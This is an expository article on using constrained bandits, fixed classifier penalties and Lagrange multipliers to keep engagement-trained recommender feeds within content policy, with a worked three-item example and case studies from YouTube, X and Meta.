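# Constrained bandits and constrained reinforcement learning for keeping recommenders within content policy

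## Why a recommender trained on engagement drifts toward rule-breaking content

A recommender system is software that selects a few posts, videos or products from a large stock for each user and puts them in order. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, after a workshop with practitioners from seven platforms, that most large social platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the user will click, watch, like, comment or share. These platforms also have a content policy, a set of rules on what users may post and what the system may recommend. An item can have high predicted engagement and still break these rules. Constrained bandits and constrained reinforcement learning are families of learning algorithms that maximise one quantity, here engagement, while keeping another,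 here the rate of rule-breaking items, under a limit.

The problem involves both violating content, which breaks the policy whether or not anyone has detected it, and borderline content, which comes close to breaking the policy but stays within it. Macdonald and Vaughan compare borderline content to driving at 48 or 49 kilometres per hour where the limit is 50.

### The stages of a feed, and where policy acts

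Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, a Google paper about YouTube, set out the usual four stages of a large video recommender. Candidate generation cuts the whole corpus down to a short list. Meta gives an idea of the scale: its retrieval systems go from billions of items to thousands and then to a few hundred in hundredths of a second. A prediction model then estimates what the user would do with each candidate, for instance the probability of a click and the watch time after it. In the third stage the system combines these predictions into a single ranking score and sorts by it. A common formula is a weighted sum,

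score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

where each s is a predicted behaviour and each w is the weight that the operator, or a search procedure, has given it. Re-ranking comes last and adjusts the order for things that depend on several items at once, such as variety. Real formulas are messier than the sum suggests; Cunningham and colleagues put the number of extra terms and adjustments at often hundreds. The count of stages also varies. Meta (2023) listed four for Instagram's Explore page, with two rounds of ranking, and there are three in Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, a page updated in June 2026.

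A platform can apply policy at several points along this line. Removal takes an item out of the corpus, so no later stage can select it. Ineligibility keeps an item out of recommendations but leaves it on the platform, where people can still reach it by search or a link. Demotion keeps it among the candidates but lowers its ranking score. YouTube has used both ineligibility and demotion. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by the company, dates its first classifiers for racy and violent videos to 2011; these kept the videos out of recommendations altogether. When sensational tabloid material began to appear on homepages in 2015, YouTube demoted it. Its January 2019 policy on borderline content also affected only recommendations and left the videos available, and YouTube expected it to affect less than one percent of the content on the site. Gillespie, who groups such measures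 as "reduction", observed that the major platforms were only beginning to acknowledge how much they relied on them.

Removal alone is not enough, because a platform can remove only the violations it has found and has chosen to tolerate borderline material. Demotion needs an integrity classifier, a model that estimates the probability that an item violates the policy, and such models make mistakes. Any item that is neither removed nor made ineligible for recommendation competes for the top of the feed on its ranking score.

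### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest model of a recommender that learns from its own results is the multi-armed bandit. In each round the learner picks one of several actions, or "arms" (here, which item to show), and receives a random reward r from that arm. The reward is whatever signal the operator has chosen to maximise, such as a click or a minute watched. The learner does not know the arms' average rewards beforehand, and over T rounds it tries to

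maximise E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

with E for the expected value. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees some information about the user and the candidates, and the best arm may differ from one user to the next. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, study a version in which a list of d features x describes each possible choice, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features:

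E[r | x] = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ_d x_d.

The learner has to estimate the weights θ, which are the same for all choices. Production systems often replace the sum with a neural network.

A bandit learner sees the reward only of what it shows. If it always shows its current favourite, an item that it has underrated may never get a second chance. Nguyen, Zelditch and colleagues (2026), in *BanditLP*, a LinkedIn paper on email recommendations, describe the result as a "rich get richer" loop, in which models go on recommending items similar to those already popular. Exploration is the remedy: the learner sometimes makes a choice in order to learn from it. In its plainest form,

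aₜ = a random candidate with probability ε; otherwise the candidate with the highest estimated reward,

where aₜ is the choice in round t. YouTube's system does something close to this, since, as Wu and colleagues explain, it moves a random candidate to the top of the list with a small probability. Other methods aim their exploration better. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm gives each arm the benefit of the doubt and ranks it by the highest value that the data still make plausible; Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm at random and picks the arm with the highest draw.

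Regret measures how much reward the learner has lost along the way. If r* is the expected reward per round of the best policy that respects whatever limit the operator has set, and r(aₜ) is the expected reward of the choice made in round t, then

regret(T) = [r* − r(a₁)] + [r* − r(a₂)] + … + [r* − r(a_T)].

When regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero, which is the usual standard for saying that an algorithm learns.

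Bandit models assume that today's choice does not change tomorrow's situation. A Markov decision process drops the assumption. It has states s, actions a, a probability of moving from each state to the next given the action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the YouTube model of Wu and colleagues the state is the user together with the candidate videos, and the action is an ordering of those videos. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the largest

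J(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …].

The difference matters for a feed because a video that gets a click and then ends the session can score well under a bandit but poorly under a learner that counts the whole visit.

### What the reward leaves out

None of these objectives contains a term for the content policy. Suppose two candidates differ only in that the first breaks a rule, and users engage with the first slightly more. The learner will rank the first higher, and the clicks that item then collects will confirm the estimate and keep it there. Drift is a rise in the share of violating content shown that results from the learner maximizing reward in this way. It requires no preference for rule-breaking, only a higher reward for violating content. The size of the difference affects how long the learner takes to detect it, but not the final ranking.

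Nguyen and colleagues write that most recommenders built on contextual bandits optimise a single objective, typically clicks or another engagement measure. A company may well care about policy violations too. Cunningham and colleagues list the prevalence of policy-violating impressions among the topline goals that platforms set for their teams, but they distinguish such goals from the terms in the ranking formula. These goals do not affect the order of a feed until someone builds them into the ranking score.

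A better reward does not necessarily prevent this drift. YouTube trains on satisfaction as well as clicks, using a model that predicts how users would answer a survey, and this should help with videos that people click on and then regret. But YouTube concedes that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Satisfaction doesn't measure whether a video breaks the platform's rules, so the learner needs a separate signal for that. In constrained methods, this signal is the cost, which measures violation for each item shown, and the operator sets a limit, τ, on its expected value.

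### Does engagement rise near the line?

A recommender trained on engagement drifts toward rule-breaking content only if that content gets more engagement, at least from some users. The best-known claim that it does comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, in his note of 15 November 2018, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (full copy in Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). He wrote that Facebook's research suggested that "no matter where we draw the lines for what is allowed", people engage more on average with content as it approaches the line, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. He said the pattern held for almost every category of content. He reported that photographs just short of breaking the nudity rule had drawn more engagement before Facebook began to demote them, and so had offensive posts just short of breaking the hate-speech rule. On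 a press call the same day, he repeated the claim slightly more cautiously, saying it "seems to be true" (Facebook, 2018).

Facebook did not publish the data behind the claim, and the note contains no figures or account of how anyone measured an item's distance from the line. The note also concerns permitted content, so applying it to violating content requires extrapolation. The note's description of the line's position makes that extrapolation reasonable. If engagement rises toward the line wherever Facebook draws it, the most likely explanation is that engagement rises with provocativeness in general, so items beyond the line would get even more. Zuckerberg drew a related conclusion, that moving the line would not change the incentive. Meta has since moved it. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that the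 company was dropping certain restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. If the 2018 account is right, such a change permits some posts that used to violate policy but leaves the incentive to approach the new line.

Cunningham and colleagues offer wider support, though for "quality" scores rather than policy violations. Many of their participants had found negative correlations between quality and predicted engagement, which were sometimes large and were stronger for political and health content. They also cite a 2019 internal Facebook analysis in which items with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality by the company's own scoring. They warn that ranking itself can produce such correlations. A feed that ranks on engagement and quality together will show a low-quality item only if its engagement is high, so among the items users see,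 the two will tend to be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated across all available items. The participants still thought the underlying relation was often real.

In some experiments, chronological feeds showed users more untrustworthy or abusive content than engagement-ranked feeds did. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of impressions from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Twitter users on a chronological feed saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts per day. Cunningham and colleagues, who report both results, note that the engagement-ranked feeds already included quality terms. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what ranking by engagement alone would have done.

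YouTube objected more directly in a 2021 post, saying it had seen no evidence that borderline content is on average more engaging than other content. It pointed out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. But YouTube had been demoting such videos for two years by then, so their low view counts partly reflect the demotion. The two companies were also discussing somewhat different material, since YouTube's examples are mostly misinformation and Zuckerberg's include near-nudity and insults. An average over all viewers is also the wrong test for a personalised system. A contextual bandit learns which item is best for each user, so if a small group engages most with borderline or violating videos, it will learn to recommend those videos to that group, whatever the average is. YouTube's evidence gives good reason to doubt that engagement favours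 such content uniformly across a platform, but it does not show that an uncorrected learner would avoid drifting toward it.

### An example with three types of item

A small invented example lets us compare the methods directly. A platform has three types of item, each with an expected reward per showing and a probability that an item of that type violates the policy.

| Type | Expected reward | Violation probability |
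|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Edgy | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Violating | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Half of the items in the third type break the rules, which is how the type got its name. The operator wants an average violation rate of at most τ = 0.03 over everything the system shows.

Suppose a bandit learner starts by showing each type equally often. The average reward is (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.80)/3, or about 0.63, and the violation rate is (0.01 + 0.05 + 0.50)/3, or about 0.19, which is already six times the limit of 0.03. If the reward is a click, recorded as 1 or 0, the gap in average reward between violating and edgy items reaches two standard errors after about forty showings of each type. From then on, the learner gains little by showing anything but violating items. As exploration dies away, it shows only those, for a reward of 0.80 and a violation rate of 0.50. In 10,000 such showings, about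 5,000 items break the rules, while the limit permits 300. The cumulative violation, or total excess over the limit, is 10,000 × (0.50 − 0.03) = 4,700.

Regret would not reveal the problem. The benchmark r* is the reward of the best policy within the limit, and a learner that ignores the limit gets a higher reward than r* in every round, so its regret is negative. Any guarantee about regret therefore has to come with one about violations. Removing the third type entirely would not be enough, because the learner would settle on edgy items, which have a reward of 0.60 and a violation rate of 0.05, still above the limit.

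The numbers are made up, and they greatly exaggerate the share of violating items. In 2021, YouTube said that consumption of borderline content that came from its recommendations was "significantly below 1%", and it aimed to keep such views below 0.5% of all views. Violating items on a real platform also differ from one another far more than a single table row can show. The example keeps the one feature that produces drift, which is that items more likely to violate policy earn a higher reward.

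The two tests of a method are whether it stops drift, which here means bringing the violation rate down to 0.03 and holding it there, and how much engagement it gives up. The fairer baseline for that loss is the highest reward any policy could achieve within the limit. The unconstrained reward of 0.80 is misleading as a baseline because much of it comes from items the operator does not want to show at all.

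## Classifier penalties with a fixed weight in the ranking score

The simplest way to bring the content policy into the order of a feed is to take points away from items that probably break it. If p is the violation probability that the integrity classifier gives an item, the system ranks by

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ − λp.

The new last term is the fixed penalty, where p serves as the cost and λ is a constant the operator picks. The rest of the system can stay as it is. For instance, a bandit learner maximises r − λp instead of r, and any regret guarantee it had carries over to the penalised reward.

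### The penalty as a price

Write r for the weighted engagement of an item. If item A is more likely than item B to violate the policy, A still outranks B when

r_A − r_B > λ(p_A − p_B),

that is, when its extra engagement exceeds λ times its extra risk. The constant λ is therefore a price: the engagement that an item has to bring in to pay for one more expected violation. Here are the scores that several prices give to the three types of item in the invented example, where the operator wants a violation rate of at most 0.03.

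| λ | Plain | Edgy | Violating | Top type | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.800 | Violating | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.497 | 0.585 | 0.650 | Violating | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.575 | 0.550 | Edgy | 5% |
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.550 | 0.300 | Edgy | 5% |
| 3 | 0.470 | 0.450 | −0.700 | Plain | 1% |

Violating items have a reward 0.20 higher than edgy ones and a violation probability 0.45 higher, so edgy items take the top place once λ passes 0.20/0.45, or about 0.44. Edgy items have a reward 0.10 higher than plain ones and a violation probability 0.04 higher, so plain items take the top place once λ passes 0.10/0.04 = 2.5.

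No fixed λ by itself produces a violation rate at the 3% limit. As λ increases, the rate jumps from 50% to 5% and then to 1%. At exactly λ = 2.5, plain and edgy items tie, and a system that broke the tie at random with equal probability would have a violation rate of 3% and a reward of 0.55, the highest reward any policy can reach within the limit. But the formula does not specify random tie-breaking, and the smallest change in either reward ends the tie. To stay under the limit, an operator has to set λ above 2.5 and show only plain items. This gives up 0.05 of reward, about 9% of what was achievable, and leaves two thirds of the permitted violations unused.

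The jumps are so large because the example has only three types. With millions of different items the rate falls in many small steps as λ rises, and it never goes back up. To see why, let item 1 win at price λ and item 2 at a higher price λ′. Then

r₁ − λp₁ ≥ r₂ − λp₂ and r₂ − λ′p₂ ≥ r₁ − λ′p₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ′ − λ)(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0, so item 2 is no more likely to violate the policy than item 1. An operator can therefore raise λ gradually until the violation rate in today's feed falls to 3%.

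A fixed penalty weight that works on today's feed may not work on tomorrow's. Suppose the operator sets λ = 0.5, so that edgy items rank first with a score of 0.575, against 0.550 for violating items. Then the reward for violating items rises from 0.80 to 0.85, perhaps because of a news event or because the people who post them have learned what spreads. Their score is now 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60, so they rank first. The violation rate rises from 5% to 50%, although the operator has not changed the policy, the classifier or the penalty. Any reward above 0.825 would have had the same effect.

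A higher price buys some safety. At λ = 1 the violating type would need a reward above 1.05 to win, which is impossible if the reward is a click recorded as 1 or 0. One can even turn this into a guarantee. If no item's engagement can exceed R, and every user always has at least one candidate with engagement r₀ and violation probability p₀, then the winning item satisfies

p ≤ p₀ + (R − r₀)/λ.

With R = 1 and a plain item always available, keeping every winning item's violation probability at or below 0.03 requires λ = (1 − 0.50)/(0.03 − 0.01) = 25, ten times the weight at which plain items win in the example. An item that every user would click then loses to a plain one if its violation probability is 0.04, so the penalty is nearly a ban. The bound also holds only if p is correct. A smaller fixed λ discourages violations but does not guarantee a limit on how many occur. Lagrange-multiplier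 methods instead start with a limit on violations and adjust λ until the feed meets it.

### Factors, thresholds and removal

Many systems demote by multiplying instead of subtracting:

score = r × m(p),

where the factor m(p) is 1 for an item that is certainly clean and shrinks as p grows. With m(p) = 1 − p the three types score 0.495, 0.570 and 0.400, so edgy items win. The deduction now grows with engagement, since an item loses rp points, and a popular violating item pays more than a dull one. This makes the example sturdier. A violating item with a reward of 0.85 scores only 0.425, and it would need 1.14 to overtake.

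With the factor, high enough engagement can still offset the penalty. Taking logarithms gives log r + log m(p), which is again a penalised score, but with the penalty measured in percentages of engagement instead of points. A violating item outranks an edgy one if it is 1.9 times as engaging. Clicks alone cannot produce that difference here, but many ranking scores add up dozens of predicted behaviours, and a twofold difference between two candidates in such a sum would not be unusual.

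Another variant leaves scores alone below some threshold t and demotes only above it:

score = r if p < t; score = r − D if p ≥ t,

with D a constant deduction. The operator spares the large mass of items on which the classifier has only a faint suspicion. The price is a cliff at t, since an item just under the threshold pays nothing at all. With t = 0.4 only the violating type pays, and any D above 0.20 puts edgy items on top. No D, however large, brings the rate below 5%, because edgy items are exempt.

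As D goes to infinity, the penalty becomes removal from the feed, since no amount of engagement can get an item with p above t shown. (Making λ infinite without a threshold instead sorts items by p alone and uses engagement only to break ties.) Removal does limit the quantity of violations to some extent. If the classifier is right and everything shown has p below t, the violation rate is also below t. An operator who relies on this alone to keep the rate within 0.03 must set t to 0.03, which removes every edgy item and leads back to the plain feed with its reward of 0.50.

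Penalties and removal also differ in their effects when a user has few candidates. A penalty can only change an item's rank relative to the others. If someone follows ten accounts and all ten post material that receives the same deduction, the order of the posts stays the same and the user sees all of them, whereas a filter would remove them and leave the feed short.

Another way to limit quantity is to cap reach. The Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who work on platform safety, describes a recommender that stops recommending an item once 10,000 people have received it. Such a cap applies however engaging the item is, and it needs no classifier. But it limits each item separately, so a second violating post can reach 10,000 people too, and the cap doesn't limit the share of violating content in the feed as a whole.

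### X's published weights

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking formula than its competitors have, so it offers an example of weights used in practice. According to the notes to its May 2026 code release (X, 2026), a model based on Grok, its in-house language model, predicts how likely the viewer is to take each of fifteen actions on a post. The post's score for the For You feed is the weighted sum of these probabilities, with positive weights for likes, replies and shares and negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting.

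The weights became public on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* for a Russian security site. X has since changed some of them. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who goes through each release with the help of an AI model.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Weight, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
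| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Copying the link to share it | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −234 |

The weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will like or report the post. Reports the post has already received do not enter the sum. X added a comment to the code to clarify this because many users, after the August release, had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, the average probability of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. A typical post therefore loses less than 0.234 points to the report term for every 0.5 it gains from likes, which lowers its score noticeably but does not cancel the gain.

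The two columns also show that a penalty can weaken relative to rewards while its weight stays the same. The weight on a report did not change between August and December, but the weight on a like rose by 42%, so the number of predicted likes needed to offset a predicted report fell from 468 to about 331. Even for "not interested", whose weight X raised several times, the number fell from 86 to 79. Other rewards moved differently (a copied link still counts for 20), so these changes do not show that negative reactions now matter less in general. In the invented example, if the operator raised all engagement weights by 42% and left the penalty at 0.5, the effective penalty would drop to 0.35, below the 0.44 at which violating items win. When Twitter first released its formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted that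 platforms tend to change these weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the file once.

X penalises a viewer's displeasure here, rather than a rule violation. Of the four reactions, reports come closest to a judgement that a post breaks the rules. But a person who enjoys rule-breaking posts is unlikely to report them, so the model should predict few reports from that person and deduct little from the posts' scores. The penalty is then weakest for the viewers to whom a personalised learner increasingly shows such posts.

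X applies its content policy mostly through filters. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, the system picks the 50 posts with the highest scores, runs visibility checks on them and shows 35, using the surplus to fill gaps. Each check allows the post, hides it behind a warning or drops it. The labels in the code cover spam, malicious links, sexual content, gore, abuse and incitement to hatred, among others. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow have to pass 26 more checks than posts from followed accounts. One reason, JOPR explains, is that X tunes some of its spam labels to catch as much as possible, which produces more false alarms. A false alarm does less harm when it hides a stranger's post than when it hides one from an account the viewer chose to follow. A high enough score can therefore outweigh the penalty for annoyance but not many of the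 labelled violations, at least in recommendations from strangers.

X has not made public how it attaches the labels. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports, citing TechCrunch, that X withheld the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules, so that spammers could not use them to get around the filters. Outsiders can therefore see the exact penalty for a predicted report, but not how confident the classifier must be before a post is filtered out.

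The formula also demotes some posts by multiplying their scores by a factor below 1. JOPR lists a factor of 0.75 for posts from unfollowed accounts and a declining series for repeated posts by one author: 0.625 for the second post, 0.4375 for the third, and never less than 0.25. These factors serve variety and familiarity, not content policy. Combining them with additive penalties can raise a post that should be demoted, because multiplying a negative score by 0.75 brings it closer to zero. X's code avoids this by first mapping all negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, in their original order, and then applying the factors.

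Two newer pieces of the code come closer to a policy penalty. Since November, X has had labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and X says a post labelled for fishing for replies gets no credit for its predicted replies. Mick thinks this rule is live but could not confirm it, because the last switch is missing from the public code. The other piece, switched off in December, would penalise posts for how they spread, whatever they are about. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post draws more than 7 reposts per 100 likes or far more link clicks than usual.

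### Facebook's list of demotions

Facebook bases its penalties on predicted violations, but it has published only the categories, not the numbers. Meta's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021) provided the first list in September 2021. Tobitt (2021), in *Facebook shares publisher dos and don'ts to avoid content demotion*, counted 28 categories, many of which concerned low quality, such as news articles without a named author. Two directly concerned the content policy, covering content likely to violate the Community Standards (Facebook's rules on what users may post) and content borderline to them. The "likely violating" category covers content that Facebook suspects of a violation but has not removed, so it works as a demotion above a threshold.

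The current version, Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, says that the strength of a demotion may depend on how confident the system is in its prediction and how often the poster has broken the rules before. In the formula, confidence is p, and using the poster's history amounts to having a separate λ for each account. Meta may also temporarily change its enforcement in one region or during a critical event. The weight is therefore fixed only in the sense that people set it, and the page does not tie it to a limit on violations.

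Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, a log of changes to the list, records that the company deleted the borderline category in October 2023 because it had moved to personalised ranking for such material. Meta now makes suggestive photographs, profanity, gory images and borderline hate speech less visible "for those who prefer not to see it". A uniform penalty would demote such posts for everyone. The personalised penalty spares users who seem to want them, whose engagement rewards a learner for recommending content closer to the policy line. The change makes sense as a way to serve individual taste, but it does less to prevent drift toward that line, and Meta does not say whether any demotion remains for people who show no objection.

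*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook note, describes a one-month test of ranking penalties that did not use classifiers, in countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence. The team chose measures that ignore a post's content partly because fact-checking and classifiers covered these countries poorly. One measure reduced the distribution of posts that had passed through two or more reshares. Another slowed the spread of posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares. The last removed from the ranking score a prediction of how much interaction a post would get from further sharing, which is equivalent to setting one positive weight to zero. Each measure ran on a share of a 3% test group, with a 1% control group, and the team planned to track inflammatory posts and misinformation as well as sessions and interactions. The note calls the measures' effects "proven"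 and mentions earlier use in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, but it gives no figures and was written before the test had any results.

### The demotion failure of 2021 and 2022

These penalties work only if the ranking code applies them, and for some months Facebook's did not. Alex Heath reported in The Verge on 31 March 2022, citing an internal report, that engineers had noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed in October 2021 (quoted in Gruber, 2022). Posts flagged by outside fact-checkers were gaining distribution instead of losing it, and views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge died down after a few weeks, then kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

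AI Incident Database's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), a copy of a report from the news site Protocol, dates the fault itself to 2019. Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* reports that, besides misinformation, the system failed to properly demote nudity, violence and Russian state media.

According to the copy of The Verge's article in AI Incident Database's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". This figure describes how much of the feed the fault could have affected, not how much of what people saw was harmful.

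Accounts also differ on what went wrong. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, writes that the feed promoted the posts it was meant to demote, which would mean a negative λ in the formula. Engadget's wording suggests that the penalty was not applied (λ = 0). A rise in views of up to 30% is consistent with either account.

Meta spokesman Joe Osborne confirmed a software bug and said the company had traced and fixed it. Futurism's *Facebook boosted harmful content* quotes him as adding that it had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". He did not say which metrics. If he meant engagement, the reply is not very reassuring, because removing a penalty on engaging posts should leave engagement unchanged or raise it. The evidence consists of a leaked report, made public through one outlet, and a company statement that disputes the report's importance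 but not its main facts.

The long delay fits the way a fixed penalty works. The system computes a score, sorts by it and never compares the resulting violation rate with a target. A penalty can therefore fail without producing an error, and someone has to notice the effects in the feed. A method that adjusts λ to meet a limit has to measure the violation rate continuously. It would not have repaired the broken code, but a rate that kept climbing while λ rose would have been hard to overlook.

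### Meta's retreat from demotion in 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would weaken its ranking penalties, in the same post that loosened its rules on immigration and gender. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* quotes the post, in which Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global policy, wrote that Meta demoted too much content that its systems predicted "might violate" its standards. He said Meta was getting rid of most of these demotions and would require greater confidence that content broke a rule before applying the rest.

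This changes two of the quantities above, since D goes to zero for most categories and t goes up for the rest. Truth on the Market's *Meta's Announcement the Return of Online Free Speech* (2025) reproduces remarks in which Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta made the change because its filters took down a lot of content that they should have left alone. He called the higher threshold for removals a trade-off, because the filters would also catch less of the content that does break the rules.

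The complaint about mistakes has merit. In the invented example, half the items of the violating type break no rule, so a system that demotes the whole type demotes half of them wrongly. Suppose the operator demotes everything with p of at least 0.4 and then raises the threshold to 0.6. The compliant and violating items of this type all get their full score back, and because they are the most engaging items on the platform, the violation rate rises from 5% to 50%. Real items are spread over the whole range of p, so the trade-off between wrongful demotions and violations is more gradual. How gradual depends on how many items lie between the old and new thresholds and how engaging they are.

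Kaplan did not say which demotions Meta would end, and little is known of what followed. Within about a week, Platformer reported that Meta had stopped demoting misinformation in the United States. In July 2025 Meta deleted fourteen categories from its list. Most concerned spam and low-quality content, such as pages full of advertisements and unoriginal news, but one covered posts by people who repeatedly break the rules. Meta kept the "likely violating" category, with a revision on terrorism.

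The list does not always match what the ranking code does. In October 2024 Meta noted in the same log that it had not demoted fake accounts since 2022 and had neglected to record the change. The log also has no figures on how many posts each demotion affected or how often users now see violating content, so readers cannot tell from it whether the new thresholds raised the violation rate.

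## Lagrange multipliers: setting the penalty from a limit

With a fixed penalty, the operator chooses a price and the violation rate follows from it. A Lagrange multiplier reverses this: the operator chooses the limit τ, and the algorithm looks for the price that meets it. The problem is to

maximise E[r] subject to E[c] ≤ τ,

where r is the reward of a shown item and c is its cost. The choice is among all policies, including those that pick at random between items. The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

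L(π, λ) = E[r] − λ(E[c] − τ), with λ ≥ 0.

To see why this helps, suppose an opponent sees the policy π and then picks λ to minimise L. If π breaks the limit, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. The opponent's best choice against a policy that keeps within the limit is λ = 0, which leaves E[r]. Maximising L against this opponent therefore means maximising E[r] over the policies that keep within the limit, which is the original problem.

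The method swaps the order of play, so that λ comes first and the policy responds. For a given λ the term λτ is a constant, and the best response maximises E[r − λc], which a ranking formula with a fixed penalty already does. The slope of L with respect to λ is τ − E[c], so a small step downhill gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − τ)),

with η as the step size. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use this same rule with the total cost of an episode. The algorithm alternates between the two steps: it improves the policy for the current λ, measures the cost, and raises λ if the cost was above the limit or lowers it if the cost was below.

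### The price of a limit

At the optimum, the multiplier and the limit satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

λ(E[c] − τ) = 0.

The multiplier is zero unless the policy reaches the limit. In the invented example, a limit of 0.60 would have no effect, because even the violating type has a rate of only 0.50. The multiplier would stay at zero, and the learner would always show items of that type.

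At the limit of 0.03, the best policy is the even mix of plain and edgy items, with a reward of 0.55. A mix of plain and violating items could also meet the limit, but it could contain only about 4% violating items and would earn a reward of 0.51. The multiplier at the optimum is 2.5, the value at which plain and edgy items have equal reward after the penalty.

λ also measures how much reward the operator would lose by tightening the limit. At τ = 0.02, the share of edgy items has to fall from a half to a quarter, and the reward falls to 0.75 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.525. The loss is 0.025, which is λ times the change in the limit, 2.5 × 0.01. λ stays at 2.5 anywhere between τ = 0.01 and τ = 0.05. Above 0.05, the best policy mixes edgy and violating items, and λ drops to about 0.44, the penalty at which those two types tie. Each equal tightening of the limit therefore loses at least as much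 engagement as the one before. Tracking λ gives the operator a running estimate of this marginal loss, which a hand-picked penalty does not provide.

### What it costs to find the multiplier

Suppose the system starts at λ = 0 with η = 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the learner is given the rewards and violation probabilities, and that the measured cost of each round equals its expected value.

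| Round | λ before | Type shown | Measured cost − τ | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Violating | +0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.47 | Edgy | +0.02 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.49 | Edgy | +0.02 | 0.51 |
| 103 | 2.49 | Edgy | +0.02 | 2.51 |
| 104 | 2.51 | Plain | −0.02 | 2.49 |
| 105 | 2.49 | Edgy | +0.02 | 2.51 |

One round of violating items raises λ past 0.44, the point at which the recommender switches to edgy items. Their cost exceeds the limit by only 0.02, so λ then rises slowly, and 102 rounds pass before the recommender switches to plain items. After that, it alternates between edgy and plain items, and the average cost settles at the limit.

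The last column is also a ledger. Each update adds η times that round's excess, so as long as λ has never hit zero and been cut off there,

total excess so far = λ/η.

When the alternation begins, the total excess is about 2.5. The algorithm must accumulate that much excess to reach the right λ, because only excess raises λ. If a round is a day with a million showings, the example produces about 2.5 million violations above the allowance, 470,000 of them on the first day. Once the max(0, …) has cut λ off at zero, the total excess is smaller than λ/η, because the cutoff discards some rounds in which the cost was below the limit. If λ stays bounded, the average excess per round therefore shrinks toward zero.

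A larger step reduces the total excess but does not make the first round any cleaner. With η = 100, λ jumps to 47 after the first round, and 23 rounds of plain items bring it down to 1. Edgy and plain items then alternate, and the total excess stays between 0.01 and 0.03. It is this small only because the 23 cautious rounds offset the first, a form of cancellation that the section on separate limits discusses. With η = 1,000, the method stops working properly. The first round raises λ to 470, and the learner shows plain items for 24 rounds until λ falls to zero, then shows violating items again. This 25-round cycle repeats indefinitely. Its average cost is 0.0296, within the limit, but its average reward is 0.512 instead of 0.55, and one round in 25 has a violation rate of 50%.

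A better starting point reduces the total excess more than a larger step does. If the run starts at λ₀, the total excess is (λ − λ₀)/η, so an operator who starts at 2.5, perhaps using the value from an earlier run, gets almost none. Starting too high reduces engagement instead. From λ₀ = 5, the system would show only plain items for 125 rounds.

### When a fixed penalty does as well

If nothing changes, the multiplier ends up at a constant, and a fixed penalty with the same value gives the same ranking scores. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows that fixed weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs between the objectives. The paper adds that there is no simple formula for the limit a given weight will produce, so anyone setting weights by hand has to search for them. The multiplier's advantage is that it automates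 this search. YouTube also automates the choice of ranking weights, using a procedure described in the next section, while the short-video company Kuaishou chose a fixed multiplier for a session-level system covered later.

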